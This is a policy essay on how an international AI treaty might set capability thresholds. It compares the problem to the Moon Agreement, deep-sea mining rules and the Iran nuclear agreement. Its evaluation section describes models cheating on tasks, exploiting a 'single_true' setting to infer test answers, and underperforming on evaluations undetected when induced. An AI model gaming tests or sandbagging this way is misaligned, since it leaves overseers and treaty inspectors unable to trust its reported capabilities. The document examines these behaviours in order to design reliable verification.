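These tests measure skills that might be useful for designing a pathogen, not the ability to design one. OpenAI wrote that it was difficult to choose cutoffs for the three new tests, and set them provisionally after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored well below most of the cutoffs, so modest changes to them would not have altered the overall result. Such changes could alter the result for a better model, and the parties to a treaty would need to set the cutoffs before anyone knew the scores.

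### How far the tests can be trusted

A model's measured capability can depend heavily on scoring rules, such as how refusals are counted. One of OpenAI's biology tests for the High level has 60 questions and a threshold of 80%. Astra refused to answer many of the questions because OpenAI had trained it to avoid dangerous topics. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 63%, which is below the threshold. OpenAI counts them as correct, to avoid underestimating the model, and gets 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refusals in its own tests, which would give about 86% here.

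The same problem affects the time horizon, one of the best-known measures of general capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the tasks to a model. It fits a curve of the model's success rate against how long the tasks take people. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows the model succeeding half the time. In 2026 METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

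At a doubling time of four months, the gap between 11.3 and 71 hours is about 11 months of progress, and the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about a year and a half. Even with the scoring rule settled, the 11.3-hour estimate has an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which spans three doublings, or another year of uncertainty. More tasks would narrow that interval but wouldn't settle how to score cheating. In this respect, the scoring rule is like the bias correction for Soviet nuclear tests, which shifted every estimate in the same direction no matter how many explosions the Americans recorded.

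It isn't obvious how a treaty should score attempts in which a model cheats. If the model cheats because it can't do the task, the attempt should count as a failure. But a model that finds an unexpected way around its instructions may be showing the capability that a treaty on loss of control is about. Negotiators would have to decide whether to measure a model's ability to do useful work or its ability to get around instructions in dangerous ways.

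The software around a model changes its score too. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, scored Astra at 62.7% with its standard set-up and at 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Astra would have crossed a treaty threshold of 80% with the second set-up but not with the first. The standard set-up allows fairer comparisons between companies, but the higher score is probably more relevant to safety because anyone who wants the capability will use the better software.

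Ordinary mistakes in test design can be just as damaging. In a test that OpenAI has since retired, models had to pick out working proteins from groups of five without knowing how many worked. Some early versions of the model inferred the answer from a software setting whose name included "single_true".

A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, or score below its ability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can underperform on evaluations without being detected when testers push it to. The evidence comes largely from such tests and doesn't show that Astra underperforms on its own initiative. Even underperformance that people induce is a problem for a treaty, because a government could have its developers train a model to score just below the threshold.

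Company testing doesn't face quite this threat, because the company has at least some interest in knowing what its own model can do. OpenAI tries to get a model's best performance by testing a version that rarely refuses at its strongest settings, and still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. Foreign inspectors would need the same access, plus some assurance that the model they tested was the one the developer used.

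### Markers that could bind states

For Astra, OpenAI relied on an overall judgement by its own leaders, a method that would be hard to use in a treaty. Unlike a fixed score, such a judgement can account for contaminated tests and odd results. But if China's officials judged a Chinese model to be below the threshold, the United States would have no agreed rule for showing that they were wrong.

A benchmark score is easier to dispute and to repeat. The treaty would have to specify the software, the time and computation allowed, and how to treat refusals and cheating. Because models learn published questions, it would also need a supply of unpublished ones and a custodian both sides trusted. A benchmark would probably have to be replaced every year or so, which would require something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure on a much shorter cycle.

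One advantage of time horizons is that they are measured in hours, which diplomats can understand. If restrictions began at 40 hours, a working week, and the current estimate was 11.3 hours with an interval of 5 to 40, a rule based on the upper end of the interval would trigger at once. A rule based on the central estimate would trigger about seven months later if the trend continued. A longer horizon on software tasks provides little direct evidence about weapons, so the measure seems better suited to deciding when to begin close inspection than when to stop development.

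A third possibility is to define the threshold by a demonstration. The parties could name several widely used programs and agree that a model crosses the threshold when it breaks into, say, three of them without human help. This is close to what OpenAI's experts did. Other governments could check that an attack works without seeing the model's weights, although they would need the test records to confirm that no person had helped. But a failed attempt would be weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, as the difference between OpenAI's results and Irregular's suggests. The programs' makers would keep fixing flaws, so the same threshold would get harder to reach each year. Whoever checks an attack could also use it until the flaws it exploits are fixed.

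The companies' thresholds for AI that improves AI would be the most difficult to verify. OpenAI has two markers for its Critical level. The first is an AI research scientist better than any human, and the second is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If that pace lasts three months before OpenAI declares the threshold crossed, the company will already have made as much progress as it would have in 15 months at the 2024 rate. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could compress two years of earlier progress into one, which is only a twofold acceleration. This marker could give an earlier warning because it is based on what a model could do, but that also makes it depend more on judgement. Most of the evidence for either company's threshold is in the developer's own records.

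Finally, a treaty could be triggered by an incident. The clearest stop in training in these cases came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in had a victim outside the company, and nobody needed to interpret a benchmark. Governments might find it easier to agree on what to do after such an event than on the meaning of "hardened". But an incident trigger takes effect only after the incident has happened. That may be tolerable for a break-in that engineers can contain and repair, but it would not be for an engineered pandemic or a system that people could no longer shut down.

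## The Moon Agreement and deep-sea mining: rules due when a technology becomes feasible

The Montreal Protocol and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited things that countries could already do. Two treaties, one on mining the Moon and the other on mining the deep seabed, come closer to a conditional AI agreement, because each postponed the rules for a new industry until the technology was nearly ready.

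### A promised regime for lunar mining

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, known as the Moon Agreement, in December 1979. Under Article 11, the Moon's resources are "the common heritage of mankind", and nobody can own them while they are in place. Paragraph 5 of the article commits the parties to establish an international regime to govern the exploitation of these resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible".

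This is a kind of capability threshold, and it is fairly sensible because the duty begins shortly before mining does. But the parties promised only to create rules later. Article 11 lists the purposes of the future regime, including safe development and an equitable sharing of the benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that helped to explore the Moon. It does not specify who may mine, who would issue licences or how large each share would be.

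The agreement also doesn't define "feasible". A robot that extracts a few litres of water from lunar ice would show that mining is technically possible, perhaps decades before anyone can make money from it. No body is responsible for deciding when mining has become feasible. The closest substitute is a review conference, which the UN Secretary-General must convene if a third of the parties request it and a majority agree. The conference must consider how to implement Article 11(5), taking into account "any relevant technological developments". With the present 17 parties, six would have to request the conference and nine would have to agree, and it could still conclude that mining was not yet feasible.

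The Moon Agreement also leaves unclear whether a party may start mining if the regime is late. Parties may collect samples and use lunar minerals to support their missions, but the text doesn't specify when such use becomes exploitation. Article 15 is much more definite about inspection, requiring parties to open their lunar stations, vehicles and equipment to one another on reasonable notice. Until the regime exists, parties could inspect a mine but would have no mining rules to check it against.

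### National laws and the Artemis Accords

The agreement needed only five ratifications and entered into force in 1984. The United Nations' depositary record, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, lists 17 parties, including Australia, Mexico, the Netherlands and Pakistan. France and India signed but never ratified. The United States, Russia and China did neither, although, according to *New Executive Order Calls for International Agreements for Space Resource Rights*, the major space powers had all joined the four earlier UN space treaties. The promise to negotiate therefore doesn't bind the countries most likely to make lunar mining feasible.

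In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its companies own the resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg and Japan later passed similar laws. An American executive order (Federal Register, 2020) says the United States does not consider the Moon Agreement "effective or necessary". It also instructs the Secretary of State to object if anyone treats the agreement as customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty.

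The same year, the United States and seven other countries were the first to sign the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and other celestial bodies. In Section 10 of NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), the signatories affirm that extracting space resources is not inherently a claim to own territory, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids. Vietnam became the 78th signatory in October 2026, according to NASA.

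Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement took effect in January 2024. McGill's *The Moon Agreement* reports that it was the first country to withdraw from any UN space treaty, and that it gave notice less than six months after signing the Artemis Accords. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two decisions were connected.

A UN working group is drafting principles for space resources and hopes for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space* (2026), a meeting transcript. At another meeting of the same session, the American delegate said no further legally binding agreements were needed. The Greek delegate suggested several models for a future legal framework, including the body that manages the international seabed.

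### A two-year clock for the seabed

That body is the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which has 172 members and meets in Jamaica. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created it to manage the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which is also common heritage. Mining companies are mainly interested in potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The nodules are abundant 4 to 6 kilometres deep in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. The ISA had issued 31 exploration contracts by July 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). A company needs further approval to mine commercially, and the ISA has been developing rules for that since 2011.

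A supplementary treaty of 1994, usually called the Implementation Agreement, covers cases in which a company is ready to apply for permission to mine before the rules are finished. The company's state can ask the Council, the ISA's 36-member executive body, to finish them. The Council "shall complete the adoption" within two years, as quoted in IISD's *Obstacles remain to developing robust comprehensive deep sea mining rules*. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application, based on the treaties and any provisional rules it has adopted.

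This avoids the hardest question in the Moon Agreement, which is whether mining is feasible. A company's willingness to invest is already some evidence of feasibility, and its government only has to send a request to set the deadline. But a government that sends the request probably wants mining to begin, and the consequence of a missed deadline also seems to favour that government.

Nauru, a Pacific island state, triggered the deadline on 25 June 2021, with effect from 9 July. It acted for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, and claimed that NORI would soon be ready to apply to mine, according to UiT's *Nauru and Deep-Sea Minerals Exploitation*. Clifford Chance's *The Republic of Nauru officially requests completion of deep seabed exploitation regulations* (2021) describes Nauru as "no longer willing to wait". By then, the rules had been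 in development for ten years.

By March 2023 it was clear that the Council might not finish. It drafted a decision to accept applications from 9 July but was still debating whether it could delay their approval, according to TRT World's *UN to accept applications from firms that want to mine ocean's floor*. This was unclear because the words "consider and provisionally approve" can be read as allowing the Council to refuse or as requiring it to agree. Greenpeace International (2023), which opposes seabed mining, argued that the treaties did not explicitly require the ISA's legal and technical commission to recommend either answer, and urged the Council to use its powers to protect the marine environment.

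The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without any mining rules. NORI did not apply at once, so the Council did not have to choose between the two readings. The Council adopted a decision on how to understand and apply the two-year rule, and governments went on negotiating.

### The American route

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The United States has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea. It relies on its own 1980 law, meant as an interim arrangement while governments negotiated the convention, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

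On 21 January 2026, NOAA, the agency responsible for these permits, revised its regulations to let companies apply to explore and to mine at the same time. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day. It asked for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, up from the 25,000 it had proposed earlier. This area partly overlaps with areas that the ISA has assigned for exploration to NORI and to a sister company sponsored by Tonga, Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML). In May, NOAA found that the application fully complied with the 1980 law. The company expects the permitting process to finish by the first quarter of 2027.

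The American permit could still face legal challenges. According to Legal 500, unilateral mining arguably violates customary international law, and opponents could sue under American environmental laws. But the same corporate group that had wanted the ISA to hurry could now apply to a second regulator.

In response, the ISA's legal and technical commission investigated whether contractors had broken their obligations, an inquiry prompted largely by NORI and TOML, according to *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (Koch, 2026). The two companies took the ISA to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The case concerns the legal limits of the ISA's discretion and is the first contentious case brought before the chamber, according to *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

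The mining rules were still unfinished in 2026. At its March meeting, the Council had not settled how to share the benefits, who would be liable for damage or how to compensate for environmental harm. In July it delayed the rules again and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The annual session then ended without agreement, and blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reported that more than 45 countries supported a moratorium. By late October, the negotiations had lasted 15 years, including more than five since Nauru's request.

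### A trigger to negotiate and a trigger to comply

A trigger to comply puts into effect rules that the parties have already written, whereas a trigger to negotiate obliges them only to start or finish writing the rules. A state that signs the second kind of agreement does not yet know what the rules will require of it.

| Provision | Trigger | What follows | If the parties cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
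| Moon Agreement, Article 11(5) | Lunar mining is about to become feasible | Negotiation | No regime, and the text is unclear about whether mining may begin |
| Two-year rule of 1994 | A request by a state whose company wants to mine | Negotiation with a deadline | The Council considers any pending application without finished rules |
| Original Montreal Protocol's 50% cut in CFCs | A date in 1998 | Compliance | The cut applies |
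| Scholefield and colleagues' AI treaty | AI safety institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk | Compliance | Unsettled if the institutes disagree |

If talks take *n* years and the trigger gives *w* years' warning, the activity will be possible but have no agreed rules for *n* − *w* years. For seabed mining, *w* was two years at most, and *n* has already passed 15. During that gap, the companies that are ready have the strongest reason to start, and governments that want the minerals have a reason to help them. The United States could move quickly because it already had a law from 1980 and regulations from 1981 and 1989, which needed only revision.

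Negotiations also get harder once everyone knows who will benefit. Suppose ten states have an equal chance of getting a mine worth 100 units, and only one will get it. They are considering a 20% royalty, which the mining state would pay to the other nine in equal shares. Before anyone knows which state will have the mine, each expects 10 units with or without the royalty (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20/9 = 10), and the royalty reduces its risk of getting nothing. Once one state has the mine, the royalty takes 20 units from it and gives each of the others just over 2. A state with a leading AI developer would be in a similar position if states discussed sharing the benefits only after its company had built the system.

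However, rules written early can be bad. The original 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea contained detailed provisions on seabed mining, including production limits and compulsory technology transfers. Most industrialised countries refused to accept them, and the 1994 agreement removed or changed them before anybody had mined commercially. The Moon Agreement's drafters knew even less about the industry they were dealing with, so they had some reason to leave detailed rules for later.

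### Whether the clock forced useful work

A more favourable reading of the two-year rule is that its deadline made governments address an ambiguity they might otherwise have left until an application arrived. After Nauru's request, the Council had to consider what would happen if an application came before the rules were ready. It examined the question between formal sessions, through a dialogue that included webinars and written submissions, and adopted a decision on the rule in July 2023.

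Some evidence suggests that outside pressure speeds up the ISA's plans. In March 2026, its secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said she wanted to finish the mining rules by the end of the year, though she had previously thought they could take several more years. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* attributes the change partly to Trump's push to mine outside the ISA. But Emma Wilson of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, which supports a moratorium, said more than 30 disagreements remained in the draft, and she doubted that finished rules would bring "unilateral actors" back to the ISA. The session that summer ended without agreement, which made Carvalho's target look optimistic.

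The deadline probably produced more work, though it is hard to tell how much. The evidence that it produced agreement is much weaker. The deadline also gave opponents of mining something to organise against, and they had a reason to slow the talks if they expected the ISA not to permit mining without rules. But NORI stood to gain from a missed deadline if the Council was obliged to approve its application.

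NORI had a reason to start the clock because it needed permission to mine. An AI developer that can already train and use its models lawfully would gain nothing by asking its government to start talks on restricting them, so an AI treaty with a similar clock would need to let other parties start it. Those parties might know little about how close the developer was to the threshold. Two years would also be about as slow as a full adjustment under the Montreal Protocol.

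Drafters who can't agree on detailed rules in advance could agree on a fallback that applies while they negotiate, such as a ban on training models more capable than existing ones. Miotti's compute cap, which stays in place if the talks on an international agency fail, works roughly this way. Under such a ban, the states with leading developers would have the most to gain from finishing the negotiations, while states that preferred the ban could stall. A fallback that let development continue would reverse these incentives, and the leading developers could keep building more capable systems while the talks lasted.

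## The Iran nuclear agreement: behaviour just below a threshold

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with six powers that feared it would build a nuclear weapon: Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. The negotiators limited things that inspectors could count, and set the limits to keep Iran about a year away from having the material for a bomb. They did this because a rule that began only when a bomb was about to become feasible, like the Moon Agreement's rule for mining, would have begun too late.

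That year was Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. More generally, breakout time is how long a state would need to get from its present position to a forbidden capability.

### Four limits and a one-year target

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that fuels a nuclear explosion. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share to 3–5% for most power stations or about 90% for weapons. The same machines can do both, as a former American nuclear official explains in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). A ban on centrifuges would therefore also have ended the civilian enrichment that Iran insisted on keeping.

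The American negotiators had instructions to get breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. Breakout time depends on the size of the uranium stock, how enriched it is, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges, and the agreement limited all four.

| | Before the agreement | Under the agreement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to nearly 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
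| Stock of enriched uranium | 12,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges | About 19,000, of various types | 5,060 enriching, all first-generation | 10 years |

Breakout time doesn't include building the weapon. American intelligence thought that the remaining steps would also take about a year but that Iran could work on them while still enriching uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

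### How each limit changes breakout time

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks weapons programmes, published a worked estimate in *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*. A first-generation Iranian centrifuge did about 0.79 units of work a year, and making one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium takes about 4,000 units. The permitted machines could do

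5,060 × 0.79 ≈ 4,000 units a year,

so they would need 12 months. The 9,000 machines that Iran was running in October 2015 would have needed 6.8 months.

Starting from partly enriched uranium saves far more time. Making a bomb from a stock at 3.5% takes only about 955 units, because the centrifuges have already done three-quarters of the work. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, and enrichment consists mostly of removing the others. Reaching 3.5% means removing 800 of them, and going from there to 90% means removing fewer than 200 more.

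One bomb requires 1,053 kg of the 3.5% gas, and in November 2015 Iran had 8,306 kg ready for further enrichment. If the agreement had cut the centrifuges from 9,000 to 5,060 but left this stock alone, breakout time would have risen only from 1.6 to 2.9 months. The table combines the two limits. Its first and last rows are the Wisconsin Project's estimates, and the middle rows are interpolations between them.

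| Stock of 3.5% uranium | Breakout with 9,000 centrifuges | Breakout with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 months | 12 months |
| 300 kg | 5.3 months | 9.4 months |
| 700 kg | 3.3 months | 5.9 months |
| 1,053 kg or more | 1.6 months | 2.9 months |

Defense One compares the limits to sliders, because negotiators can loosen one if they tighten another. For example, 9,000 centrifuges with no stock give the same breakout time, 6.8 months, as 5,060 centrifuges with 600 kg. Harvard's Belfer Center warned that if Iran kept adding its usual 100 kg or so to the stock each month, breakout time would fall to half a year within a few months, even with no new centrifuges. The table gives a similar result, since four months of production would raise the stock from 300 kg to 700 kg.

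More centrifuges, or better ones, also shorten the breakout time. Olli Heinonen, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), calculated that adding 5,000 first-generation centrifuges and 1,000 of the next type would reduce it to seven or eight months, including installation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-IAEA official to 'Post': Iran cutting nuclear breakout time by two months*. The most advanced designs were up to 17 times as efficient as the permitted ones, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Timeline*. At that efficiency, about 300 could replace all 5,060 permitted centrifuges.

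Heinonen estimated that enriching uranium to 20% takes about 85% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. At 60%, very little work remains.

With the permitted 300 kg, the table gives 9.4 months instead of the official 12. Much of the gap may come from different assumptions about how much uranium a bomb needs. The Wisconsin Project allows 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium per bomb, including losses in manufacture. Other estimates use 25 kg, which lengthens the time to just over a year. Some experts think builders of medium skill could make a weapon containing only 7 kg, with a yield slightly below that of the Hiroshima bomb. Breakout would then take less than three months.

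The agreement stated Iran's obligations in kilograms, percentages and numbers of centrifuges, so Iran never had to accept these estimates of breakout time. The Americans used them only to choose the limits. A compute threshold in an AI treaty would also let states comply without agreeing on the estimates behind it. But it would become outdated faster, because algorithms improve, whereas a first-generation centrifuge does the same amount of work every year.

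### Inspectors and secret plants

The one-year figure applied if Iran used the plants it had declared. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, which the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls "sneak-out". Limits on declared plants would not stop that, so the agreement added inspections well beyond the usual ones.

Inspectors had daily access to the enrichment and storage sites, and the IAEA could request timely access to undeclared sites. According to the Luxembourg Forum, inspectors would also monitor key centrifuge parts and, for 25 years, all processing of uranium ore. To run a secret plant, Iran would then have needed secret sources of both centrifuges and uranium.

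American analysts also had a good idea of what Iran's first-generation centrifuges could do. They had more than a decade of IAEA reports on them, and the United States reportedly ran some itself to test its assumptions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). They knew much less about the advanced models Iran installed later, so estimates of breakout time became less precise just as that time was getting short.

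### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes

The UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006 and agreed to lift them in Resolution 2231, which it adopted in July 2015. New sanctions normally need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members, so Russia or China could have prevented their return if Iran broke its word. The resolution got around this with a snapback, a procedure that restores earlier sanctions unless a positive vote stops it. Paragraph 11, quoted by The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference work, and a later draft reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library give the steps:

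1. A participant in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return.

The vote is on keeping the sanctions lifted, so an American, British or French veto is enough to bring them back, and a Russian veto can't prevent that. A participant can start the procedure if it believes that Iran has seriously broken its commitments, and no court or panel has to agree.

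This gives an accuser a lot of power. The same sanctions return whether Iran is moderately over its stockpile limit or close to a bomb, which may help explain why the European governments waited so long to trigger them. The resolution, and with it the option to restore sanctions, was also due to expire on 18 October 2025.

It was also unclear who counted as a participant. The United States left the agreement in 2018, but in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) it claimed a "fixed right" to start the snapback of sanctions, because the resolution named it as a participant. It argued that the agreement was only a non-binding political arrangement, so leaving it could not change the resolution. The sanctions did not return that year.

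### From compliance to 60% enrichment

President Trump announced the US withdrawal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran was still fully complying with the limits in January 2019, when the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, again put its breakout time at about a year. Iran began to exceed the limits that summer. By June 2020, it was enriching to 4.5% with more than 6,100 first-generation centrifuges and held 1,088 kg of enriched uranium, slightly more than the Wisconsin Project's figure for the amount needed for one bomb.

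In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra inspections and allowed only the ordinary ones required by an older agreement with the IAEA. By October 2023 it had uranium enriched to 60% and could make enough weapons-grade material for a first bomb within weeks. The estimates below come from the Arms Control Association, the Congressional Research Service and, for February 2020, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*.

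| Date | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| Before an interim deal in 2013 | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the 2015 limits | About 12 months |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months (range 3.1 to 4.6) |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months |
| March 2022 | As little as one week |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week |

### The strikes and the loss of inspection

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but Israel attacked first, and the inspectors still don't know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The United States joined the attack and bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. Earlier that year, American intelligence had assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

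The strikes did great damage but did not destroy the uranium enriched to 60%, much of which was in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. In May 2026, American intelligence estimated that Iran could build a weapon in nine to twelve months, unchanged since the strikes, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026).

Britain, France and Germany started the snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the option expired. On 26 September, the Council rejected a six-month delay proposed by Russia and China, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned two days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

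Iran doesn't accept that the UN sanctions returned. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the European notification an abuse of process with no legal validity, and argued that the UN's measures ended when Resolution 2231 expired. A snapback can avoid a veto in the Security Council, but governments still have to enforce the sanctions at their own ports and banks, and a government that accepts Iran's argument has an excuse not to.

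Talks in early 2026 failed. On 28 February, two days after the third round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A memorandum in June called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions but not a permanent end to them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). By 21 November the negotiations had stalled over the same uranium, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

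Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but none of the bombed sites. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, and in November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's figure of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further, dates from June 2025. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in October that it had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged plants. But on 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister refused access to the bombed sites until the war was definitively over, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He suspected that the agency wanted to learn how well American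 weapons had worked.

The attack set back Iran's plants, but everyone outside Iran now knows less about its most dangerous material than before.

### Bargaining from just below the line

Iran's early breaches look like bargaining rather than a secret attempt to build a bomb. Iran told the IAEA about each step in advance and chose steps it could reverse, and its officials promised to return to the limits if the other parties delivered sanctions relief.

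Iran's position just below the threshold brought it some gains. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article based partly on conversations with officials, describes an informal understanding in 2023 under which Iran slowed its accumulation of uranium enriched to 60% while the United States held off on oil sanctions. In November 2023 and March 2024, the United States also persuaded its European partners not to censure Iran at the IAEA, partly because it feared Iran would respond by expanding its programme. Iran sped up its production of 60% uranium right after the November meeting anyway. In January 2024, the head of its atomic agency said that Iran had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules.

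The threats became more explicit in April 2024, when a commander warned that Iran might rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked its nuclear sites. Israel's response that month was limited, but over the following months it crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed Iran's best air defences. Iran toned down its nuclear threats and quietly did research that would help it build a bomb. That research was a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

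An argument by the political scientist Tristan Volpe helps explain why the leverage failed. He argues that a state far from a bomb has trouble making believable threats, while one very close to a bomb struggles to convince rivals that it will keep its promises. By 2024 Iran had the second problem. Its rivals could take little comfort in a promise to stop just short of a bomb if it could finish a bomb's worth of uranium in a week.

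Other scholars are more positive about staying near the threshold. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that states able to build nuclear weapons are less likely to become targets in disputes. Fuhrmann thinks the deterrent works when a state can make the material for a weapon, has a lot at stake and isn't unambiguously seeking a weapon. According to the 2026 article, Iran arguably met all three conditions and still failed to deter an attack. That counts against the theory, but it is only one case. Iran was also losing its allies and air defences at the same time, so it's hard to tell how much its nuclear position contributed to the attack and how much its weakness did.

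The time a rival needs to react also matters. JINSA (2022), an American group critical of the agreement, argued that if Iran's breakout time fell below two months, the United States and its partners might not detect a breakout and respond in time. A government that believes this has a reason to act before its rival crosses any threshold. Formal models of preventive action examine this choice.

A compute threshold in an AI treaty could let states take up a similar position. Suppose a forbidden model requires 10^26 FLOP of training and a state's chips can perform 10^25 FLOP a month. Breakout takes ten months if the state starts from nothing, but only one month if it may keep a model already trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and continue training it. The almost-finished model is comparable to Iran's enriched uranium, so drafters who want a long warning would have to limit what states keep below the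 threshold as well as what they build above it.

### A penalty slower than the capability

A snapback of UN sanctions takes up to 30 days. When Iran's breakout time, the time it needed to produce a bomb's worth of material, was a year, sanctions would have returned about 11 months before it could finish. By 2022, Iran could have produced that material about three weeks before the Security Council had to vote, and the sanctions would then have taken more time to hurt Iran.

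Governments took far longer to decide to start the snapback than the procedure itself took. The IAEA verified Iran's first breaches in July 2019, and the Europeans did not notify the Council until more than six years later, after Israel and the United States had bombed the sites. Because the consequence was automatic, a veto could not delay it, but governments were still reluctant to start the process. The snapback also penalised only Iran, and provided it no compensation when the United States left the agreement and reimposed its sanctions.

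An AI treaty could start the countdown to penalties automatically, for example when inspectors report a breach, and set smaller penalties for smaller breaches. Penalties arrive in time only if breakout time, the time a state needs to reach the forbidden capability, is longer than the total time needed to detect the breach, decide on a response and act. If those steps take two, four and six weeks, they take twelve weeks in total, so a limit that leaves a state eight weeks from the capability is too loose.

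### Two readings of the record

Supporters of the agreement say that the limits worked while everyone kept to them. Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off*, published in 2015, compared the promised breakout time of one year with a breakout time of two or three months and a reactor at Arak that could have produced one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year. The record up to 2019 supports this view, since Iran exceeded the limits only after the United States had left. Iran's breakout time then fell from a year to about a week within three years.

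Critics reply that the limits only postponed the problem. Some were due to lapse after eight years, when Iran could have built advanced centrifuges, and in year ten it could have run any number of centrifuges at its main plant. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first expiries that would have shortened breakout time were due in January 2026. On this view, Iran could have waited and then approached the threshold lawfully with better centrifuges.

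The evidence for the first reading is better, but it covers only about three and a half years. The second is a forecast about a period the agreement never reached. The collapse brought forward the outcome that critics had predicted, since Iran was about a week from having enough material for a bomb almost four years before the first of those expiries. Critics might answer that an agreement one American president could abandon was never likely to last.

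American officials said that even a full return to the limits would not have restored the original one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. A rough calculation by strategicsimplicity in *Coming Up Short* suggests that by 2026, even removing every centrifuge and all the enriched uranium would extend it to only six or seven months.

In February 2026 the American negotiators demanded a permanent deal, while Iran was preparing to offer a pause in enrichment of three to five years, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. The parties to an AI treaty would have the same argument over duration. The drafters could replace the expiry date with a condition for relaxing the limits, such as meeting an agreed safety standard, so that no party could escape them just by waiting.

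## Incentives to race or defect as the trigger approaches

Iran kept its uranium at 60% enrichment, just short of weapons grade. A party to a conditional AI agreement could also stop just short of the threshold, or it could leave the agreement or cross in secret. Its choice depends partly on what it would gain by crossing, how likely inspectors are to catch it, and what it would lose if they did.

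### How likely detection has to be

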